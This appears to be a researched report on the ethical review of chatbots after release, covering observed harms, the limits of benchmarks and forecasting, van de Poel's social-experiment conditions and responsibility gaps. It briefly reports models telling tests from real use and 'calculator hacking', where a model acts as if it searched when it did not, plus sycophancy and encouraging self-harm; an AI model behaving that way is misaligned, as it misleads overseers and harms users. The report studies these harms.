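# Reviewing the moral risks of general-purpose conversational AI after release

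## What is being reviewed, and why must review continue after release?

A general-purpose conversational AI system, or "chatbot" for short, is a computer program that answers in natural language on any subject and is not built for one particular task. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Each uses a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to hold a conversation. People use the same chatbot to draft a letter, ask about a symptom, fix a spreadsheet and seek comfort when they are distressed. Companies release these systems to very large numbers of people before anyone knows all their effects, and keep changing them afterwards.

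Some of those effects are harmful, and this report covers how people find and judge them once a chatbot is in use. "Moral risk" means the possibility that releasing or changing a chatbot wrongs or harms someone, including by treating them unfairly or reducing their autonomy. If a chatbot quietly steers someone into a decision, that person may have grounds to complain even if the decision turns out well. "Ongoing review" is the cycle, repeated after release, of finding harm, judging it, deciding what to do, acting and reporting.

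### The chatbot and the people around it

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose systems from companions with a persona, such as Replika and Character AI, and from voice assistants for set tasks, such as Siri and Alexa. Users pay little attention to these categories. Shevlin notes in *All too human?* that people have used ChatGPT for romance, although OpenAI neither developed nor marketed it as a companion. By May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, and consumers were also using general-purpose chatbots as health tools by default.

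A product with so many uses also combines harms that would otherwise be spread across separate products. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) compares five classes of AI system and finds that only chatbots built on large language models are strongly linked to every category of harm it lists. The paper classifies systems rather than counting cases of harm, but its finding fits the way people use these chatbots.

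Any conversation involves or affects several parties. The provider develops the model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that puts the model into its own product or service, as a bank does when it builds a help desk on another company's model. OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT. The user is the person typing, and a third party is anyone else the conversation affects.

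These parties see different things. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the monitoring of health products between developers, who track whether the system's behaviour drifts, and the organisations that adopt it, which watch how people use it and whether those people are safe. The two groups often don't share their data. Third parties are in the worst position because they may never learn that the conversation took place.

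### What a conversation can do

The gravest cases involve harm to users. Between 2024 and 2026, several news stories reported the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, many of them over thousands of messages. These reports do not establish what part the chatbots played. *A pragmatic classification framework* proposes counting the conversations in which a system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

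A chatbot can also reinforce a delusion. If a user who believes the program is alive asks whether it is, the chatbot may reply that it is conscious and longs for freedom. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), lists such claims among eight chatbot behaviours that it classes as risk factors for psychological harm. Another is a promise to take the user's side whatever the evidence. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made that model markedly more sycophantic.

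Dependence is easiest to see when something interrupts it. When Replika suspended erotic roleplay in January 2023, one user complained that the company "took away my best friend". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorted 575,000 social media posts about AI harms from an 18-month period and placed 19,100 under addiction, dependency and over-reliance, and 8,477 under grief over companions that had changed or disappeared. These posts show that such experiences occur, but because people choose what to post, we can infer little from them about how common the experiences are.

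A chatbot can give dangerous false advice even when it is capable of giving the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), members of the British public worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

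The standard worries about third parties are that a chatbot will help someone commit violence against them or will defame them. A man who wants to hurt a former partner might ask how to track her phone and receive working instructions; Akpinar and colleagues list help with unauthorised monitoring among their eight behaviours. An employer might ask about a job applicant, and the chatbot might invent a fraud conviction. Both cases are hypothetical, but fabrication is common. About one in six posts in *Move Fast and Mend Things* concerned invented or inaccurate output.

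Other harms, such as bias, spread across society. When researchers suggested to Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo joined in. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, call this the yea-sayer effect. The harmless words "I agree with you!" become harmful in reply to a hateful remark, so nobody can judge the reply without seeing the remark.

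Loss of privacy is another risk. The Meta AI app reportedly published personal chats without users fully realising it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites this case as Incident 1101 in the AI Incident Database, a public register. An incident is a recorded event in which a chatbot caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. The same paper cites a case of distorted public knowledge, in which the news app NewsBreak published a story about a Christmas Day murder that AI had invented. Outsiders could read and correct that story, but a chatbot can give the same falsehood to thousands of people privately, in different words each time.

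### Why tests before release are not enough

Providers test their models before release. They run benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and employ "red teams" to provoke bad behaviour. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, explains why these methods leave gaps, and later evidence mostly supports his argument.

The most obvious of these gaps is scope. A benchmark covers the behaviours its makers thought of, and red teams generally look for harms that the provider anticipated, according to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025). Dinan and colleagues conceded that their own published safety checks can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none.

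Results may also fail to carry over to real use, and the medical trial is the best evidence of this. Working alone, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Among the trial's 1,298 participants, those using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better. Users left out symptoms, models misread questions, and people did not reliably pick the right suggestion out of several. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the exam while the people using it scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with simulated patients was not much help either, because the simulated patients scored better than real people and their results correlated only weakly with real people's. The models tested (GPT-4o, Llama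 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may question patients better, but a provider could not learn that from exam scores.

A test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Most benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A high safety score may therefore show only that the model did well under one particular definition of safety.

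Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, the test results will be misleading.

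Some harms develop only over time, and tests of single replies will not find them. Akpinar and colleagues point out that one affectionate or flattering reply may be benign even when a long run of them is not, and that much depends on who is reading. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, describes a case of this kind, in which the failure lay in the design of the interaction and checks on individual outputs could not detect it.

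### Can forecasting fill the gap?

Mollen doubts that forecasters can confidently predict the social impact of chatbots, because people use them in such complicated settings. Forecasters often poll experts until they agree, and striking but improbable scenarios can draw attention away from more mundane but likelier ones. He adds that large models are opaque even to their makers and may acquire abilities that smaller versions lacked, though researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or result from how researchers measure them.

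The OpenAI study is the most serious challenge to this scepticism. Williams and colleagues took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the frequency of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with real traffic after release. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older test built from prompts that had previously caused problems.

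That is a real advance, but it has limits that matter for review. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. The method also grades one reply at a time and does not follow what happens to the user. It needs conversations from an earlier release, so it still depends on observing real use.

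Rare failures are even harder to find in testing. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but it will happen about a hundred times in a billion real conversations. A harm's exposure is the number of occasions on which it could have happened. For popular chatbots, exposure is so large that even a tiny share of users who show suicidal intent amounts to many people.

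Even a perfect forecast would go out of date, because users bring new purposes and providers replace the model. In the OpenAI data, bad behaviour typically varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next, although adjustments OpenAI made during that period make the comparison less clear. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that people experience a new model as a change to something familiar, which affects trust and emotional attachment as well as capability.

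### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions have built their habits around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

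Even a slow technology can pose this dilemma, which is sometimes confused with the complaint that technology moves faster than institutions. *Look! It writes bad poetry!*, an article from the University of Technology Sydney, applies the dilemma's name to a remark of that sort by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Speed does make the dilemma worse. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, which left little time to learn about its effects before it became entrenched.

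Chatbots fit Collingridge's account imperfectly. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can alter it for everyone in a day, so change stays technically easy, but users' reliance on the model becomes entrenched. The Replika users who lost a "best friend" were suffering from a change to the product, and the Reddit study accordingly recommends keeping established models available during transitions where possible. That advice is hard to apply if the established model is the harmful one. Because correcting a model late can also harm its users, there is a strong reason to review it early and often.

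Reuel and Undheim (2024) conclude in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that the rules for such systems must develop along with the systems. Mollen similarly argues that some knowledge can come only from real use, which relates to the idea of release as a social experiment.

### When release was a single decision

Earlier ethical guidance focused mostly on the period before launch. In 2019 the French prime minister asked for an inquiry into the ethics of digital technology, and the national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) studied chatbots as part of it. CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) appeared fourteen months before ChatGPT. It contains 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. Its guiding idea is "ethics by design", which means that developers should examine every technical choice that might cause ethical tension, look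 for a remedy, and test it in realistic conditions.

The committee wanted users to be able to flag unwanted expressions after release so that developers could modify the system, and it worried about long-term effects on language and intimacy. But it treated the evaluation of chatbots during use as a research topic, not as a standing duty of the manufacturer. The opinion shares responsibility among user, developer, "trainer" (whoever selects the data and tunes the model) and manufacturer, with no separate role for a deployer who builds on another company's model.

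Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022), in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design*, came closer to ongoing review. Their framework, which grew out of the earlier paper by Dinan and colleagues, helps researchers decide whether and how to release a conversational model. Researchers using it state the intended use and audience, imagine the likely impact, try to measure it, consult outsiders, set access policies, are open about limitations, and collect feedback for later versions. Bergman and colleagues treated safety as resilience, the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats and changes in values, rather than as "the absence of risk". They also discussed releasing a model in stages and revoking access if a new danger appeared.

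Still, feedback is the last of the eight elements, and the mechanisms are modest, either a reporting form or a web page where people can post problems. These suited the intended cases, in which a research group publishes its model for other scientists or puts a small demonstration online. The group can shut down a demonstration with a few hundred visitors when something goes wrong, but a service that millions of people rely on every day needs someone whose job is to keep looking for problems.

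### The cycle of review

Suppose that after an update a chatbot starts asking lonely users not to leave, saying it would miss them. Somebody first has to establish that this happens and roughly how often, through complaints, research or automated checks on conversations.

Judging a chatbot's behaviour is different from measuring it. The same message may comfort some users and lead others to withdraw from their friends. Akpinar and colleagues separate measuring a behaviour from choosing which behaviours to monitor, which they describe as partly a value judgement. A detector cannot make that choice. Bergman and colleagues give the hard case of a companion chatbot that comforts millions and harms a handful, and observe that different ethical systems will judge it differently.

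Then someone with authority must decide whether to leave the behaviour alone, warn users, retrain the model, restrict the feature for some people, or withdraw the update. Acting on the decision includes checking that the remedy works. Akpinar and colleagues warn that outright suppression can push users towards less restrictive services and can hide how many harmless conversations a detector flags as dangerous (false positives).

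Reporting means telling people outside the team what it found, what it did and why. Williams and colleagues suggest that providers publish their forecasts of bad behaviour along with the rates they later observe, which would help outsiders judge how far to trust the next forecast. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* adds that the findings must shape the requirements, training and tests for the next version. For example, calculator hacking appeared in real traffic with GPT-5.1, and by GPT-5.4 it was one of 20 behaviours for which the researchers made a forecast. Only measurement after release showed that this forecast was wrong by a factor of 21.

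## What ethical standards can a review apply?

Once reviewers know that a chatbot has begun asking lonely users not to leave, they need a standard for judging whether that is acceptable. Medical research has rules, developed over decades, for when researchers may expose people to something whose effects are not fully known. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) adapts those rules to new technologies. He treats introducing a technology as a social experiment and sets out sixteen conditions for running one responsibly.

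### Release as a social experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little practical experience of it to judge its benefits and risks. Whoever introduces such a technology is experimenting on society, whether or not they call it that. He would prefer that they experiment deliberately, by starting small, watching what happens, and changing or stopping the experiment if it does harm. This is also his response to the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology introduced in small steps stays easier to change while people learn about it.

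Because such experiments can hurt people, he bases his limits on four principles of medical ethics. Non-maleficence means not doing harm, and beneficence means doing some good. Respect for autonomy means protecting people's ability to make their own choices. Justice means sharing risks and benefits fairly and following a fair procedure.

These principles are too general to apply directly, so van de Poel examined three codes for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US rules known as the Common Rule. He labelled each article with the principle or principles that could justify it, and found at least one for almost every article. In two places the codes also assign duties to particular people, which he labelled "responsibility". He found nothing about justice in the Nuremberg Code, which dates from the 1940s, and suggests that even the underlying principles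 may develop over time.

Van de Poel then asked whether each obligation made sense outside a clinic. The requirements to monitor an experiment and to be able to stop it carried over almost unchanged, but he had to rewrite others. Medical codes require the benefits of an experiment to outweigh its risks. Nobody can weigh benefits against unknown risks, so he asked only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits. The codes also require qualified experimenters, but a new technology has no single experimenter, since companies, engineers and governments all take part. He replaced that rule with a requirement that responsibilities be clearly divided.

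### Why individual consent is not enough

Informed consent was the rule that changed most. It requires researchers to explain the risks to each person and go ahead only if that person agrees. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, whose 1983 textbook described engineering as social experimentation, wanted to apply this rule to technology as well. Van de Poel gives several reasons why informed consent cannot be the only test.

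Informed consent is harder to apply to a technology than to medical treatment, partly because nobody can identify everyone the technology will affect. If a user tells a chatbot about a colleague's divorce, the conversation affects the colleague, but nobody will ask the colleague for consent. Even if everyone affected could be asked, requiring them all to agree would let one person block the technology, however much it benefited everybody else. A technology can also impose a risk on a whole population at once, whereas medical risks mostly fall on the patient who accepts them.

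Consent also depends on information that may not exist, because a user can't weigh a harm that the provider has yet to discover. Martin and Schinzinger proposed a looser version, in which the developer publishes what a rational person would need to know and a group of similar people consents on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that the necessary information may still be missing and that it is unclear how the group should decide. If the decision must be unanimous, each member again has a veto, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful whether the result is still consent.

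He therefore proposes several protections that together serve the purpose of consent. People must know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body must approve it, and participants must be able to influence and leave it. Because a majority could still approve an experiment that sacrifices a minority, he keeps the rights to influence and withdraw and adds conditions about fairness.

Clicking "I accept" may show that a chatbot user was willing to try the product, but it doesn't establish whether the provider should have offered it in that form, and it doesn't count as the colleague's consent.

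### The sixteen conditions

The table gives van de Poel's conditions in slightly simplified wording, under the principle that he mainly derives each from.

| Principle | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Non-maleficence | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits |
| | Someone monitors data and risks while addressing privacy concerns |
| | Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment |
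| | They contain risks as far as is reasonably possible |
| | They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more |
| | The set-up is flexible and avoids locking society into the technology |
| | The experiment does not undermine resilience |
| Beneficence | It is reasonable to expect social benefits |
| | Responsibilities for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment are clear |
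| Respect for autonomy | The subjects know about the experiment |
| | Democratically legitimate bodies approve it |
| | The subjects can influence how it starts, runs, changes and stops |
| | The subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or particularly benefit |
| | Hazards and benefits fall fairly |
| | Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims get compensation |

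The conditions on scaling up, flexibility and resilience draw heavily on thinkers who distrusted grand plans. Karl Popper argued for reforming society piece by piece, and Collingridge wanted decisions that people could later undo. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky warned that trying to prevent every foreseeable risk can leave a society less able to cope with surprises.

Van de Poel's conditions are prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it in the case at hand. He says explicitly that they are not a checklist. They are also provisional, and if following one often led to bad results, that would be a reason to revise it.

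### An example: a chatbot that remembers

Suppose a provider's chatbot starts every conversation afresh, and the provider wants it to store what users say and draw on it months later. A woman who once mentioned her brother's drinking might then find the chatbot asking about him at Christmas. How well this feature meets the conditions depends heavily on how the provider carries out the change.

Reviewers could check several conditions using documents and simple tests. They could ask whether the provider first tried the memory feature with paid volunteers, and whether it can turn the feature off without shutting down the whole chatbot. The launch plan might start with 1% of adult users and specify what results would justify expanding further. It should also name the person who can stop the launch. Reviewers could delete a stored fact and see whether the chatbot still used it. They could also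 ask a sample of users what they believe the chatbot remembers. If most of them think it forgets everything, the provider has not informed them, even if the information is in its terms of service.

The expected benefits are easy to describe. For example, someone with a chronic illness would no longer have to keep repeating their medical history. Almost any popular product could pass a test based on expected benefits, so the test does little to separate good releases from bad ones.

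Lock-in is harder to assess. The memory becomes more useful the longer a person uses it, so moving to a rival gets harder every month unless the person can take the memory along. In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) turn van de Poel's conditions into procedures for testing AI in schools. They observe that researchers rarely study lock-in directly, so they require a deliberate search for side effects. They also connect lock-in to resilience, since people who depend on one company's product and data are less able to manage without it. Reviewers could not assess this dependence on the memory feature at launch. They would have to check whether, after six months, regular users consult friends less often or struggle to make decisions alone.

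The condition on monitoring conflicts with privacy. To find out whether memory deepens dependence, reviewers would want to follow the same people for months and compare what the chatbot had stored with what it later told them. Those records are extremely private, and they include information about people like the brother, who never used the product. Reviewers could study only volunteers, but volunteers may not resemble the users most at risk. Software could count warning signs without anyone reading the conversations, but it would probably miss harms that nobody had thought to count.

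To protect vulnerable users, a provider may want to keep people in a mental health crisis out of a trial. It cannot do this without identifying them, and the obvious way to identify them is to analyse the conversations they would most like to keep private. Withdrawal is also a problem, because a user who deletes a stored memory may also delete the evidence that it did harm.

Commercial releases rarely meet the conditions on democratic approval, influence and withdrawal. Parliaments don't vote on product updates. Users can rate a reply or complain about it, but they don't decide whether the trial goes ahead, and they can end it only for themselves. To withdraw, a user can turn the memory off, but this is little help to an employee whose company requires the chatbot, and no help to the brother, who doesn't know that the memory includes him.

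Dekker and colleagues suggest ways to fill some of these gaps. An advisory committee with at least one member from each group of subjects, such as students and teachers, would give those groups a say. Ethics committees could also refer riskier cases to a national public committee. This is modeled on the American biosafety system, in which local committees can refer high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. Dekker and colleagues haven't yet tried these procedures, and a national committee probably couldn't review every update to every chatbot. It might manage to review the few that change what kind of product people are using, such as the addition of lasting memory.

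Fairness depends on the details of the launch, since early users take more of the risk in a product that will be better for later users. Some harm would be easy to reverse, because the provider can correct or delete a stored fact. But if the chatbot reveals a wife's secret to the husband who shares her account, the disclosure can't be undone, and the provider can only compensate her.

Together, the conditions would favour a small trial with informed adults, with the memory off unless they choose it and an easy way to leave. They would count heavily against turning it on for everyone at once. Reviewers could support the trial without approval from a democratic body if they could explain why a trial this limited could go ahead without it. That would be much harder to explain for a release to hundreds of millions of people.

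### Are users unprotected research subjects?

A university scientist who ignored this many conditions would have trouble getting past an ethics board. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that no such board protects the public from generative AI. Scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, which the US Public Health Service ran for four decades, led to institutional checks on medical research. Software companies, by contrast, got people used to products in "continual beta", which are never quite finished and which the companies improve by observing users.

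Taylor sees generative AI as an extreme case, because the companies have no formal mechanism for considering harm and the experiment has no clear boundary. A regulator can set up a "sandbox", a restricted setting for testing new systems, but this does little good if the same technology is already built into applications that people can hardly avoid. Generative AI also affects people's shared sense of what is true, as when lawyers file briefs that cite invented cases. Yet much regulation leaves individuals responsible for their own safety. Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include digital testing, and to hold the organisations that conduct it accountable.

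The comparison with medical scandals is limited because many people choose to use a chatbot, know roughly what it is and benefit from it. Taylor's argument applies best to people who didn't make that choice, such as those whom users discuss, and to users who don't know that a company is testing a change on them. An essay of this kind cannot show how many people suffer harm, but the lack of protection is a problem even before anyone has measured the harm.

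Mollen reaches a similar conclusion. He sets aside the claim that every new technology is an experiment and looks only at research in which people try out language models in ordinary settings such as schools and government offices. He accepts that this research is necessary and judges it by the same four principles.

On non-maleficence, Mollen argues that researchers in an open setting may be unable to identify the people they have harmed, and therefore to compensate them. Finding a problem early may not help much either. Engineers can redesign a toaster to remove a specific danger, but they cannot repair a language model so simply, and an organisation that only pays for access to the model cannot alter it at all. Mollen may be too pessimistic about providers, which can retrain a model or withdraw a feature. His point holds better for deployers, who can often only change how they use the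 model or stop using it.

On beneficence, he worries that private companies increasingly decide what to study and may choose questions that help them compete rather than ones that matter to the public. On autonomy, people may not know that they are taking part, and opting out can put them at a disadvantage if the trial is at their workplace. On justice, research may move to places with weak oversight, so that the least protected communities carry the most risk. The companies may then keep what they learn. Even a public body that runs its own trial can end up dependent on the supplier.

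Mollen argues that existing research ethics does little about this because it generally binds academic scientists and not companies. That difference also creates a loophole, because a company can collect data without the consent a university would have needed, and academics can use the data once they are public.

He proposes two remedies, which he thinks are compatible. The first is regulation, such as compulsory review by an ethics board. He cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires consent, extra protection for vulnerable people and a registered plan for some real-world tests of high-risk systems. Compulsory rules give companies a reason to comply and governments a point at which to intervene, but they cost money and can encourage superficial compliance. The second remedy is moral education, through training, workshops, voluntary review boards and the standards of journals and conferences.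 This may produce researchers who care about their subjects, but it gives subjects little protection from researchers who don't.

Regulation seems more important than training for chatbots. Training might persuade a product team to launch the memory feature more carefully, but it would not give users or the public any power over the launch.

It is less clear what the rules should require. In his doctoral thesis, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen argues that researchers often cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw in real-world research without severely altering the research. Both norms protect individuals, and it is hard to identify them in an uncontrolled setting. He concludes that such research needs oversight, but not simply the kind medicine already has.

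Van de Poel dropped the requirement of individual consent but kept the requirement that people be able to withdraw, which runs into the same difficulty when a chatbot affects people who never signed up. A provider can at least give registered users a working way to withdraw, but the realistic protection for third parties is probably to limit what the chatbot stores or reveals about them.

### Is "experiment" the right word?

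Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, rejects the whole approach. According to van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), Peterson objects to replacing the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an acceptable social experiment. He thinks the new question draws attention to how people talk about a technology, which is irrelevant to whether they should accept it. Peterson later criticised three possible motivations for the idea in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017).

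This view has some merit. If a chatbot were designed to make lonely people spend money, even a small, carefully monitored and fully reversible trial of it would be wrong, and the careful procedure would not be what matters most about it. A reviewer can use Van de Poel's framework to reject this trial, but the grounds would be its conditions on social benefit and vulnerable people, which can be applied without using the word "experiment".

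Still, the new question can bring in facts that the old one leaves out. Peterson had used the example of Harry Truman and the atomic bomb, and van de Poel answered that it clearly mattered whether there were other ways to stop the war. Likewise, it matters whether a provider could have learned about its memory feature by exposing a thousand people to it instead of a hundred million. The wording may also matter, because a company that announces a new feature will face fewer questions than one that announces a trial on its entire user base, even if both do the same thing.

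Peterson's own textbook is more favorable to the idea. According to Oxford University Press's summary of the chapter *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, the new question might be easier to answer than the old one, and several philosophers see advantages in continuous monitoring. The summary contrasts such monitoring with the formal assessments that the United States made between 1972 and 1995, before technologies were introduced. No institution has formally tested the experimental alternative, so its advantages are still a matter of argument.

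Mollen also reports an objection from Sven Ove Hansson and others, who think the concept has become so broad that it has lost its analytical value. If every new product is an experiment, calling a chatbot one doesn't distinguish it from any other new product. Van de Poel does separate experimental technologies from others by how much experience people have with them, though the boundary is blurry. Building a bridge to a familiar design is not experimental, because engineers have plenty of experience with such bridges, whereas introducing Google Glass was. A technology can also be experimental in some respects and not in others. Nuclear power has been in use for more than fifty years and is no longer experimental in some respects, but nobody has nearly enough experience of storing its waste for 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, using a chatbot to correct spelling is hardly experimental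 any more, but confiding in one throughout adolescence is.

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, makes the more precise objection that introducing a technology that depends on laws, institutions and its operators' behaviour is a different kind of experiment from those in the natural and social sciences. In those sciences, an experimenter stands outside the system under study and controls it, deciding what it consists of and under what conditions to observe it. It is doubtful that anyone is in that position when such a technology is introduced. Kroes concludes that any argument about consent has to take this difference into account.

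Chatbot providers have only partial experimental control. A provider can show two versions of its model to two randomly chosen groups and compare the results, which is an experiment in the ordinary scientific sense. But it can't control whether schools rewrite their exams or teenagers stop talking to their parents. Kroes points out that changing the kind of system under study ends the original experiment and may start a new one. Van de Poel, however, wants those in charge to adapt the technology as soon as they see harm. A provider that updates its model every few weeks may therefore be acting responsibly while making the model's long-term effects impossible to measure. Reviewers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by recording which version each user had and when.

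### When values conflict

Van de Poel does not rank his conditions, so they don't settle what a reviewer should do about the memory feature, where better monitoring means less privacy. Under his framework, reviewers must treat both duties as binding, decide which is supported by stronger reasons in this case, and defend their decision in public debate. He does not specify how to organise that debate. His framework is therefore good for ensuring that reviewers don't overlook a value, but much less useful for resolving a conflict between values they already recognise.

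Repeated deliberation gives the discussion more structure. A team picks a handful of ethical issues, discusses them with people inside and outside the organisation, chooses between possible designs and tests the choice. It then goes round again as new effects appear. To avoid seeing only what it is used to seeing, the team considers each issue from four perspectives:

- A consequentialist perspective compares good and bad outcomes. For the memory feature, the team would set the convenience for users against the damage from leaks and dependence.
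- A duty-based perspective starts from obligations and rights, such as the right to have a company delete one's data.
- A relational perspective considers how people treat and depend on one another, and who holds power. The team might ask whether users confide less in their families, and what the provider gains by knowing so much about them.
- A virtue perspective looks at the character and habits that people develop. A memory that tracks every promise could help someone become more reliable, or could save them from ever having to try.

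The team can apply these ethical perspectives to the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, which include privacy, transparency and accountability. It can also examine each issue at the level of the individual, the organisation and society. Some perspectives are less useful for certain requirements. Virtue ethics, for example, has little to add on technical robustness.

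When the perspectives disagree, none automatically takes priority. The participants must also respect each perspective's logic, so they may not calculate how much one group's right to privacy is worth against another group's rights. In the monitoring dispute, they would talk to users and to people in the brother's position, choose an arrangement such as a study of volunteers, try it, and revisit the choice once they had results. This advice is more practical than van de Poel's, and the relational and virtue perspectives can reveal harms that a list of risks and rights would miss. But the result depends on who takes part, and deliberation alone gives nobody the power to delay a launch.

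In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) tries to supply that power by building ethical checks into the software companies use to develop and run their models. The framework covers data collection, training, release and monitoring, and the system must pass three gates at each stage. A metric gate tests measurable performance and safety, a governance gate checks legal and procedural requirements, and an "eco" gate limits carbon emissions and water use. If the system fails a gate, the software can block the release, restrict the service or restore an earlier version, and a person must approve the remedy.

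Catapang's main example is a multilingual customer-support chatbot. Before release, its average toxicity score on a set of hostile prompts must be below 0.05. After release, the company retrains it if a statistical measure of drift in its replies exceeds 0.15 over 30 days, or if users report more than five harms in a month. A fairness check compares how often the chatbot recommends refunds for different groups. If the rates are 65% for one group and 55% for another, the gap is 0.10. Catapang says a rule against gaps above 0.1 would flag this, but the rule would have to cover gaps of 0.1 or more to do so.

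The choice of numbers matters even more. Five reports a month might be alarming for a small service but meaningless for one that handles 20 million queries. Catapang also proposes a rate per 10,000 interactions that takes severity into account, but somebody still has to decide how severe each harm is and how much of it to tolerate. The software only enforces these moral judgements.

The framework has the clearest rule of the three for conflicts between values, which is that a good result at one gate cannot make up for failure at another. A memory feature that was safe and popular would still have to wait if its monitoring plan failed the privacy check. This rule prevents a company from quietly trading privacy for growth, but it doesn't specify how to redesign the monitoring or guarantee a strict threshold. Catapang acknowledges that companies might set permissive limits to avoid blocking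 their own releases, and relies on independent review and written justification to discourage this. The paper includes a plan for measuring how often the gates stop harmless releases or let harmful ones through, but no results yet.

Automatic blocking also works better before release than after. Once people have relied on the chatbot's memory for a year, restoring the older version could hurt them much as the change to Replika hurt its users. A reviewer might do better to warn people, let them save what they need, and then phase out the feature.

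## Who is responsible for what a chatbot says?

Suppose a chatbot's memory reveals a wife's secret to the husband who shares her account. "Who is responsible?" may mean who ought to have prevented the disclosure (forward-looking responsibility) or who deserves blame for it (backward-looking responsibility). Accountability is the duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a court. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm.

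A person or company can have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. An engineer whose job was to keep the couple's memories apart may deserve no blame if a manager cancelled the work. The manager may deserve a good deal of blame but never have to explain the decision to anyone outside the company. The company may have to compensate the wife even if everyone there was careful, because some laws impose liability without fault.

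### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly take the blame. He was writing about Mars rovers, lifts and robot pets, and he deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had suitable control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
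2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a properly used candle burns down a house, the person who lit it answers for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer does.
3. The makers of learning machines lose this control. They can't read off what a neural network has learned, and the machine keeps changing as it adapts to its surroundings.
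4. Operators can't make up for the loss, because the machine works too fast for them, has information they lack, or runs where no expert is available.
5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in the building strands an executive on the 34th floor, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so blaming it would be unjust.

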